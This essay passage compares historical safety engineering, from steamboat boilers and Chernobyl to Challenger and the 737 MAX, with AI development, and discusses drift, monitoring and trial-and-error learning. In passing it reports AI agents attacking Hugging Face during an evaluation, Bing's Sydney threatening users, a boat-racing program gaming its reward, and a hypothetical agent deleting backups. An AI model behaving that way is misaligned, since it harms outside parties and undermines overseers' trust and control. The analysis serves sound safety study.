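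Langlois and colleagues, who compare cars with steamboats, put the American road death rate per 100 million vehicle miles at 18.2 in 1923–27, 6.0 in 1957, 5.5 in 1967, 3.4 in 1977 and 2.6 in 1987. Most of the fall came before the new standards, as roads, brakes and drivers improved. But progress had slowed sharply by the time Nader wrote his book. The rate fell by only 8% in the decade to 1967, then by 39% in the next decade. The safety law doesn't account for all of that later drop, because a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour was introduced in 1974.

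Many drivers also resisted seat belts. Regulators wanted 1974 models to start only after the people in front had buckled up, but drivers hated this so much that Congress stopped it the same year. In the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a belt. States began requiring people to wear them in 1984, and today about nine in ten do. Steamboat crews had likewise overridden their safety valves, and in both cases the safeguard did little good unless people used it.

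### Reactors

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) draw a lesson for AI from nuclear power. In their account, engineers first built reactors with inherent weaknesses and added devices to keep those weaknesses in check. The devices generally worked, but Chernobyl convinced engineers that they were not enough, so they turned to inherently safe designs. This outline is fair, though the real sequence was messier.

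In a reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators insert control rods to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the reaction sped up when cooling water boiled away, whereas in most Western reactors it slows down. The rods also had graphite tips, which could briefly speed up the reaction as they went in. On 26 April 1986, operators carrying out a safety test disabled several protective systems and left the reactor in an unstable state. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods helped set off the surge that destroyed the reactor. Soviet engineers had noticed the rod problem at another plant in 1983 but not fixed it.

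About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated that the radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. After the accident, the Soviet authorities changed the rods and the fuel in their other reactors of this type, some of which still run.

*Passive safety* means that a reactor stays cool through gravity, natural circulation and other physical effects rather than through pumps and operators. Engineers were working on this before Chernobyl, partly because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Three weeks before the Chernobyl explosion, American engineers deliberately cut the flow of coolant in an experimental reactor in Idaho, with automatic shutdown disabled. As the reactor heated up, the chain reaction died down by itself. But the first AP1000, a large commercial reactor with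 passive cooling, did not start up until 2018, in China. Most of the world's reactors are still older designs with added devices, because engineers can't easily redesign a reactor once it is built.

AI differs from nuclear power in many ways, as critics of the comparison point out. For example, it has far more uses and is harder to detect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make the comparison and argues that it can still provide warnings where the two technologies differ. Chernobyl provides one such warning, because the operators' last safeguard worsened the kind of emergency it was meant to stop.

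### Is the 95% figure right?

Pinker's claim that death rates fell by more than 95%, and often by 99%, is close to right for transport and work but overstated for accidents at home. In *Enlightenment Now*, which he cites for the claim, he reports that over the twentieth century Americans became 99% less likely to die in a plane crash, 96% less likely to die in a car accident and 95% less likely to die at work. They became 92% less likely to die in a fire, and only 59% less likely to die in a fall.

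The American road death rate is now about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles, 93% below the average for 1923–27 and about 95% below the rate in 1921. Road deaths per head of population have fallen by only about 60% since the 1930s, because Americans drive much more than they used to.

Pinker credits governments as well as engineers, and how much each contributed varied by technology. Otis sold his elevator brake without a law requiring it, and steamboat builders made their boats much safer before there was an effective law. Insurers regularly inspected factory boilers decades before most states did. Legal liability did little for steamboat passengers, whose families could seldom collect damages. Regulation made the most difference to cars, because manufacturers knew how to make them safer but weren't doing it.

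### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Boilers, lifts and airliners are popular examples partly because they turned out well. Anyone predicting how a new technology will turn out should also count the products that stayed dangerous for most of their history.

British investigators reported in 1930 that asbestos dust was scarring factory workers' lungs, and the government began regulating the factories the following year. Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. The cancers it causes usually take decades to appear, and some manufacturers concealed what they knew. Lawsuits drove the largest American producer into bankruptcy in 1982, long after most of its victims had inhaled the dust.

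Warnings about leaded petrol came almost at once. General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and within a few years several workers had died making it. In 1925 doctors warned that the exhaust would slowly poison the public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and for the next forty years the industry paid for most of the research into whether its product was safe. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the new catalytic converters. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in 2021. Drivers got smoother engines while everyone breathed the lead, which is the kind of harm Nielsen expects markets to handle badly.

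### How long it took

The dates below are rough, since people can disagree about when a technology came into wide use and when its safeguards became effective.

| Technology | Main safeguards | Who pushed for them | Deaths along the way | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboat boilers | Better pumps, pressure tests, locked valves | Mechanics, researchers, Congress | At least 2,500 by 1848 | About 35 years (1810s to 1852) |
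| US factory boilers | Inspections, design code | Insurers, engineers, states | 383 in 1905 alone | About 60 years (1850s to 1914) |
| Lifts | Automatic brake, later a safety code | Otis, then engineers' societies | No good count | None for the brake, about 65 years for the code |
| Airliners | Certification, crash investigation | Aviation companies, governments | Thousands | About 30 years (1920s to 1958) |
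| US cars | Seat belts, safety standards | Nader, Congress, states | More than 1.5 million by 1966 | Nearly 50 years (1920 to 1968) |
| Chernobyl-type reactors | Changes to rods and fuel | Soviet authorities | About 30 at first, perhaps 4,000 later | About 15 years (1970s to late 1980s) |
| Asbestos in Britain | Factory rules, then a ban | Doctors, campaigners, government | Still about 5,000 a year | Over a century (1870s to 1999) |
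| Leaded petrol in the US | Unleaded fuel | Scientists, regulators | Hard to count | 50 to 70 years (1923 to 1970s–1996) |

These cases best support the know-how condition. Engineers eventually worked out how to control or replace each of these hazards, and they knew much of how to make cars safer early on. Lifts and airliners also support the motive condition, because companies lose business when passengers are afraid. But the makers of asbestos and leaded petrol had strong commercial reasons to ignore the dangers.

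Verification was slow almost everywhere. The Franklin Institute's experiments and the Comet investigation did it well, but both began after people had died. Coverage nearly always required a law, and the law had to apply widely enough. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but a state could regulate only travel within its own borders, so the laws were virtually useless, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

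The lift brake is the only safeguard in the table that was ready when the product reached the public. The others came later, and whether AI developers can accept a similar delay depends on how bad the early accidents are (see "Can AI safety be learned by trial and error?").

Engineers can also give up a safeguard when the technology changes. Leveson describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. Similar machines had hardware interlocks, physical devices that prevented dangerous doses. The Therac-25's designers left them out because they trusted the software to do the same job. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the company added hardware safety devices.

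## Why do organisations with safety rules still have disasters?

The Therac-25 lacked a safeguard it needed, but disasters also happen when every safeguard is in place and every part works as its designers intended. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, probably crashed this way. As the lander came down, its legs unfolded, and the jolt produced a brief signal in the sensors that detected touchdown. Engineers knew this could happen and considered it normal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines before the lander reached the ground.

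*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) uses this loss to distinguish reliability from safety, which people often confuse. *Reliability* is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, over time and in given conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours. Engineers calculated that reactors of the Chernobyl design would run for an average of 10,000 years between failures.

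Suppose the network agent has instructions to delete files that nobody has opened for a year. A monitor looks for unusual commands, and deleting old files is not unusual. The backup program stores its copies as files that nobody opens unless something goes wrong. The agent deletes the backups, even though all three programs do what their makers specified. A company that tested each program separately would find no fault.

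### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents normal because they are an inescapable part of the system, even if they are very rare.

Perrow thought that such systems have two properties, which he defines in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. *Interactive complexity* means that small failures in different parts can combine in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, because a crack in the wall endangers everyone downstream but is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if a lecturer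 falls ill, somebody else can teach the class or it can wait a week. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve was sent a signal to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators believed it was shut. Another instrument indicated that the reactor had plenty of water, although water was escaping through the valve. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply, and over half the core melted.

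Perrow counts four failures. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. This is part of his case against simply adding safeguards, since each new device can itself fail or interact with the other parts. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs, and adding two safety devices raises that to 66. Most of those pairs will never affect each other, but someone has to find out which ones do.

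The psychologist James Reason described another drawback. Engineers have protected many hazardous technologies so well that no single failure can cause a disaster, but the layers of protection also make it harder for operators to see what is going on. Much of the time, operators only watch a system that runs itself.

Perrow's remedy was to simplify such systems and give them more slack, to make them smaller, or to give them up if a single accident could kill hundreds of people. But his explanation of Three Mile Island isn't the only one, because a better-run industry might have prevented the accident. In September 1977, operators at a similar plant in Ohio had also cut back the water after a relief valve stuck open, though they noticed the problem in time. An engineer at the company that made both reactors recommended clearer instructions, but these hadn't reached Three Mile Island by the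 time of the accident.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, three Berkeley academics, the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, began in 1984 to study hazardous organisations that had few accidents. They called these *high-reliability organisations*, and their main examples were air traffic control, an electricity grid and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. These organisations were interesting partly because, as *Organizing for Reliability* explains, people usually learn by trial and error, but these crews did work in which the first error could be catastrophic.

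In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) granted that both theory and experience supported Perrow's view that accidents are normal, yet the organisations they studied came close to making no errors. Rochlin and colleagues considered flying from aircraft carriers the most extreme case. They reported that carriers did this with young and largely inexperienced crews, and that half of the officers left each year. At least three people checked the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane, and even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing.

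The organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed such findings into five habits, which *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises. People in high-reliability organisations look for small signs of trouble and distrust simple explanations. Managers stay close to the daily work. The organisations prepare to recover from failures as well as prevent them, and they let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do.

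The two schools make different predictions. If Perrow is right, complex and tightly coupled systems will keep having occasional serious accidents even when they are run well, and extra safeguards will sometimes cause them. If the high-reliability school is right, organisations with good habits will have far fewer accidents than others that run the same technology. But both sides expect accidents to be rare, so one accident, or ten years without one, is not enough to show which side is right.

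The broader accident record doesn't fit Perrow's categories very well. Leveson and colleagues point out that he classed nuclear weapons and airliners as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners are very safe. Mining, which he placed much lower, has always been dangerous. Perrow himself admitted that he may have partly inferred how complex each system was from how often it had accidents, which would make his argument circular. But he also cites a study of chemical plants that measured complexity and coupling more carefully and supported his argument.

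The carrier evidence has problems too. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and only seven in 2015, but by then it had fewer aircraft, and engineers had introduced angled flight decks and better landing aids. Leveson and colleagues add that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A sailor can safely call off a landing because the plane can usually go round again, and giving junior staff the power to stop something is much simpler than trusting them to improvise.

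The high-reliability researchers also chose to study organisations that knew nearly everything about their technology, changed it slowly, and counted safety as a large part of their job in peacetime. AI developers don't understand the inner workings of their models very well, release new ones every few months, and need to sell them, so they can copy these organisations' habits but shouldn't expect the same results.

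But engineers can also loosen the coupling. If the network agent's deletions take effect only after 30 days, a person has a month to notice that the backups are missing. Engineers have more control over such things than Perrow's theory suggests, which is Leveson and colleagues' main objection to it. The obstacle is usually cost, because slack makes a system less efficient.

### How damage became acceptable

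The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Perrow doesn't consider it a normal accident, because he thinks people made large, avoidable mistakes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying how competent people came to make them.

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. According to the design, the gas should not have damaged the rings at all, but engineers who examined used boosters found that it had.

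| Flight | What engineers found | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded one of the first rings by about 0.05 inches | To keep flying |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Acceptable, since a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Gas had blown past first rings on the coldest launch so far | Undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A first ring had failed to seal, and gas had eroded the second | To restrict launches formally, then waive the restriction flight by flight |

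The engineers gradually loosened their standard. They began with a rule that the rings should suffer no damage. After some damage, they asked whether a ring could survive that much. After a first ring failed, they relied on the second. They supported each decision with an analysis, and each shuttle that came home safely seemed to confirm it. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a breach of their own safety standard as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet.

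The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing. They had evidence that cold made the seals in the booster joints less effective, but couldn't prove that the joints would fail. Managers overruled them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. People who wanted to wait had to show that launching was unsafe, whereas earlier, people who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe.

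Earlier flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. It had flown successfully 24 times before the *Challenger* disaster. If the true risk of disaster had been 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. The record could therefore rule out a much higher risk, but not a risk of 1 in 25.

The second ring also gave less protection than it seemed to. Suppose each ring has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both rings fail 1 time in 10,000. But if the failure of the first makes the second fail half the time, both fail 1 time in 200. Leveson and colleagues say the managers' confidence in the spare ring contributed to the decision to launch. Developers who put several safeguards around an AI system have the same problem if, for example, they use two monitors that tend to miss the same things.

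### One sensor on the 737 MAX

A safety function drifted in a similar way on Boeing's 737 MAX. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was quicker and cheaper, and spared airlines expensive simulator training for pilots. But the new engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upwards, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down.

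Barkett and colleagues report that MCAS began as a minor system meant only for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more power over the aircraft and had it rely on one sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air, though the aircraft carried two. Boeing judged each change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots couldn't recover, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

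The 737 MAX had to pass the kind of certification that helped make flying safe, but Boeing employees acting for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did much of the safety analysis. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled some of their own engineers. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing also argued that a similar flight-control system had worked well on a military tanker, though the airliner's version differed in important ways.

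The safeguard itself brought these aircraft down, so LeCun's question about leaving out the brakes doesn't cover this case. But the crashes didn't undo aviation's long improvement in safety. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors.

### Are AI developers drifting?

Barkett and colleagues argue that four causes of drift are present in AI companies:

- *Production pressure*: competition makes safety work look like an obstacle (see "Will companies pay for safety while they compete?").
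- *False assurance from prior success*: developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof that the next model will be safe.
- *Structural secrecy*: because safety staff, product staff and executives work separately, warnings don't reach the people who could act on them.
- *Erosion of independent oversight*: companies write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

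The case for the last of these is the strongest. Boeing at least needed a certificate from an outside regulator, whereas most AI developers can release a model on their own judgement. Outside bodies such as AISI and METR do test models, but they usually need the developer's cooperation.

The evidence for secrecy comes largely from researchers who resigned and said that their companies put products ahead of safety. They know things that outsiders don't, but contented staff rarely resign in public, so the sample is skewed. The evidence on false assurance is mixed too. Anthropic raised its risk estimate in August 2026 after incidents in AI test environments (see "Have safeguards kept up with capability so far?"), rather than treating a good record as proof of safety. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for proof that it would cause a disaster. Barkett and colleagues overgeneralise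 when they say that the burden of proof has shifted just as it did at NASA.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their argument. One is that AI companies employ many people who study these dangers and know more about them than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that knowing about a risk doesn't prevent drift if the organisation stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. Another weakness is that an engineer can measure the damage to an O-ring, while it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning at all.

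Kroll and colleagues complain that developers present a model's scores on tests of bias, toxicity or alignment as evidence that the whole system is safe, though the scores describe only one part of it. They also warn against making a human overseer a *moral crumple zone*, the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't really control. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman walking her bicycle across a road and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been watching her phone. But people are generally bad at supervising a machine that rarely requires intervention. An employee who approves hundreds of the network agent's requests a day could easily end up in the driver's position.

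Many companies appoint internal critics, but Kroll and colleagues doubt that the title alone achieves much. In experiments, people assigned to argue the other side had little effect on their teams. Critics need information, protection from retaliation and some real power over the decision.

Kroll and colleagues' best example of such power comes from the software industry. Some companies set an *error budget* for an online service. A service that is supposed to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company delays new features. Executives can override the rule but have to explain why afterwards, so an engineer who wants a delay doesn't have to win the argument each time. This is a good model for safety frameworks, although it is easier for executives to agree to a limit on downtime because customers notice immediately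 when a website is down.

Barkett and colleagues fear an AI failure too large for society to recover or learn from, whereas Kroll and colleagues think that talk of existential risk distracts from harm in existing systems.

### The flights without damage

A collection of disasters can show how organisations fail, but not how often. The *Challenger* investigation illustrates the difference. When managers considered whether cold weather harmed the O-rings, they compared only the flights with damaged rings. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The presidential commission also included the flights without damage, and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

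Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters, and they acknowledge that these cannot show how often drift ends in failure. Perrow makes the same criticism of accident investigations. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an explosion blame A and B, but nobody visits the plants that had both and never exploded. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies, which found signs of normalised deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation and healthcare. That makes it more plausible that AI companies drift too, but if drift is so common, most organisations that drift don't have a catastrophe.

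An industry can have a good safety record despite a dangerous number of near misses, and that record may be partly due to luck. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 American leaks over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They weren't, because other conditions were missing, such as wind blowing towards a crowded neighbourhood.

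The high-reliability school has the opposite bias because it studied organisations that had succeeded. A fair test would follow a large group of similar organisations, starting before anyone knew which would fail. There are too few leading AI developers for that, so outsiders have to judge each one by what it does.

### What an outsider could look for

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing each revision of a company's safety framework with what happened just before it. A company that is learning would change its rules in response to new information about risk, while one that is drifting would change them in response to its competitors and make them more permissive over time.

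By this test, Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional promise to pause looks like drift, because the new rule depends on how close its rivals are. OpenAI's promise, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, to tighten its framework looks more like learning. But its 2025 framework also includes an exception for when rivals are careless, which points towards drift. A few revisions are not enough to judge either company.

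An outsider can watch for other signs too:

| What to watch | A reliable developer | A drifting developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a safety limit | Fixes the model or holds it back | Moves the limit or changes the test |
| Near misses | Publishes them with their causes | Admits them after someone else finds them |
| A more capable model | Gathers new evidence that it is safe | Points to the record of earlier models |
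| Staff objections | Answers them in writing and lets someone outside the product team stop a release | Leaves the decision with the managers who want to ship |
| Outside evaluators | Lets them choose their tests and publish the results | Controls what they see and say |

A company that dislikes a test result may change the assumptions behind the test. Silicon Valley Bank ran an internal test and found that higher interest rates would hurt it badly. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank collapsed. Outsiders can catch an AI developer doing something similar only if the developer publishes its limits before it runs the tests.

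A developer that reports 40 near misses in a year may be safer than one that reports three, because it may be looking harder for them. Aviation encourages such reports by letting staff make them in confidence and, in most cases, without punishment. If governments and customers held every report against AI companies, the companies would learn not to report near misses.

Even diligent outside inspectors can misjudge a plant's safety. Union Carbide, which owned the plant in Bhopal, also owned one in West Virginia. American safety inspectors visited the West Virginia plant and declared it very safe. Shortly afterwards it leaked toxic gas, and about 100 people needed hospital treatment. The inspectors went back, called the plant an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company.

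## Can AI safety be learned by trial and error?

The inspectors in West Virginia could examine the plant again because the leak had killed nobody and left the plant standing. Engineers have learned a great deal by re-examining systems after failures, and LeCun expects AI developers to do the same. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun objected on Twitter that nobody simply "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars, rockets or human societies. Engineering for reliability, he wrote, is "always a process of continuous & iterative refinement".

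OpenAI mostly works that way itself. In 2019 it released GPT-2, an early model that wrote passable English, in four sizes over about nine months. It feared that people would use the largest for spam and fake news, so it released that one last, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company explained that it releases weaker systems first so that developers can learn from real use what they can't learn in a laboratory, and so that governments and the public have time to adjust. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work.) OpenAI wanted to avoid situations in which people have "one shot to get it right". It added that the balance between the benefits and risks of release might shift as systems grew more powerful, and that it would then change its plans.

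Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, shows what developers can learn from releasing a system. In February 2023 it threatened some users and declared its love for one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that it went wrong in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected. Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft had capped conversations at five turns.

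### What people need to learn from a failure

Sydney was an easy case. In general, people can learn safety from failures only if those failures are:

- visible, so that somebody notices them;
- survivable, so that somebody is left to apply the lesson;
- traceable to a cause;
- informative about the next version as well as the one that failed.

The product also has to change more slowly than the lessons arrive.

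AI failures are often visible because millions of people use the products and post funny mistakes online, but some take careful study to find. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that warned hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. In testing, it had partly been copying doctors' diagnoses, because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hospital staff could not have discovered this from one missed patient.

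Learning by trial and error requires that society survive the errors, and AI meets this condition better than the others. Society has survived every AI failure so far, though some have killed people, such as the woman hit by Uber's self-driving test car. But these failures came from weaker systems, so they are poor evidence about the worst harm a later system could cause.

It is harder to say whether people can trace AI failures to a cause. When a self-driving car crashes, it is clear whose car it was. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and Narayanan and Kapoor give this as one reason social media companies face weak pressure to improve. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Fraud is particularly hard to trace because a criminal can divide it into steps that look innocent. When a model is asked to write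 a persuasive email, the request may not show whether the email is for marketing or for theft. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

A failure is most informative if the next version closely resembles the one that failed. Aircraft of the same type share the same parts, so engineers who find a crack in one know where to look in the rest. AI developers train new models with different weights, so a correction to one model may not carry over to the next. General lessons do carry over, but they don't always fix the problem. Years ago, a boat-racing program learned to circle one spot and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Developers have understood this kind of mistake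 since then, but they still can't reliably prevent it.

The biggest obstacle to learning AI safety by trial and error is the pace of development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and accident investigators often need longer than that to write a report. Nielsen adds that defending against a new threat often requires a whole society to coordinate, and that institutions move more slowly than technology.

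### Two rates

A simple model shows why pace matters so much. The numbers are purely an illustration. Let *hazard* mean the harm that AI systems would do in a year without safeguards, and suppose it doubles every *h* months. Safeguards prevent part of that harm, and developers improve them fast enough to halve the remaining share every *s* months. After *t* months, the expected harm per year is

harm today × 2^(*t*/*h*) × 2^(−*t*/*s*)

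If hazard doubles every 4 months, it grows eightfold in a year. If safeguards halve the remaining risk every 12 months, harm still rises fourfold a year (8 × 1/2). If they halve it every 3 months, harm falls by half a year (8 × 1/16).

| Safeguards halve the remaining risk every | Harm after one year | Harm after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 times today's | 64 times today's |
| 6 months | 2 times today's | 8 times today's |
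| 4 months | Same as today's | Same as today's |
| 3 months | Half of today's | One-eighth of today's |

In the top row, the safeguards improve steadily, and a company could publish an accurate chart of that improvement while harm rose 64-fold. The same safeguards would keep harm constant if hazard doubled only once a year, so in this model developers can make up for slow safety work by slowing the growth of hazard.

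The model's assumption that safeguards improve smoothly is optimistic. Real fixes come some time after a failure, and if hazard doubles every 4 months, a fix that takes a year arrives when the hazard is eight times what it was. The model also uses averages, so it can't represent a failure that makes further improvement impossible.

The four-month figure comes from measurements of what AI can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that this time horizon was doubling roughly every four months.

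Time horizon is only a rough stand-in for hazard. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have clear right answers, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model that can do two days' programming may be hardly more dangerous than one that can do a day's if it has no access to important systems. But if an attack takes a skilled person 20 hours, a model whose horizon grows from 10 hours to 20 may go from usually failing at it to succeeding half the time. Hazard also depends on how many copies people run, how the models behave, and whether defenders use the same models to repair their systems.

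### The case for having decades

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to inferring how dangerous an AI system is from what it can do at all. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use those products, and their spread through society. They think benefits and harms come mainly from use, and that use will spread over decades even if invention speeds up. This is what they mean by calling AI a normal technology, though they still consider it important and compare it to electricity.

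Electricity did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Owners first had to rearrange whole factories around production lines and change how they hired, trained and organised workers. AI may be spreading just as slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

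Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about people, such as estimating whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much companies could expand driving in each round.

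If they are right, people will give AI more responsibility only as it proves reliable, which is what trial and error requires. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paper clips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI without solving alignment. Companies can give a system only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when a reading passes a set limit, as stock exchanges did after the sudden crash of May 2010. They expect such supervision to become a large part of human work. They think that market forces will drive most of these safeguards, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and that regulation should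 fill the gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has done well while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The example is a good one, but it involves only four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, has also been aggressive and has so far suffered little for it.

For accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to nuclear power rather than to nuclear weapons, the more common comparison. Countries raced to build bombs but not reactors, because a country that runs reactors carelessly suffers much of the damage itself. Reactor accidents turned the public in many countries against the industry, which severely limited its growth. Similarly, a government that lets companies use AI carelessly will mostly hurt its own citizens, so it has little reason to join a race to the bottom. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from this argument.

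The comparison works well for an AI that runs a hospital or a power station, but less well for an agent on the internet, because the damage may be far from the people who were careless.

### Who sets the pace?

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace. The group says there were still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one study had found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, a change that mostly bypassed their institutions. The group also denies that two decades is a natural limit for learning to drive, because teenagers learn in a few months. An AI that learned as much from each hour of practice as they do would need far fewer hours.

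Above all, the group says that AI companies can adopt a new model immediately. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years AI will improve itself in a loop, with each version helping to build a better one.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also said that their view doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In their account, readers who accepted it because GPT-5 disappointed them had misunderstood it, and a breakthrough the next day shouldn't lead anyone to reject it. This makes the view hard to test by watching new models, but they are developing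 measurements to give warning when AI agents become capable of transforming a field. They admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the popularity of the original essay mainly to wishful thinking. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

The AI incidents of 2026 are a better test of the argument, and they count against one part of it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer could adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that an agent with tools and a route to the internet is already in use, and that giving it only the access it needed would have prevented the attack. But if so, slow adoption by hospitals and factories gives no protection, because a company can use a model as soon as it has trained it.

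They had already accepted something similar about misuse. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson responded to their original essay with *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, which asked whether AI is normal after all. He agreed that AI was changing employment slowly, but thought its cyber and biological risks justified extraordinary government action, because dangerous abilities can emerge that even developers didn't expect. They replied to him the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

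Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their argument about misuse relied on *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and had never relied on slow adoption, since attackers don't have to wait for others to adopt AI. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI in the same way to find their own weaknesses, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Banning dangerous models would delay attackers by only a few months, because open-weight models are that close behind.

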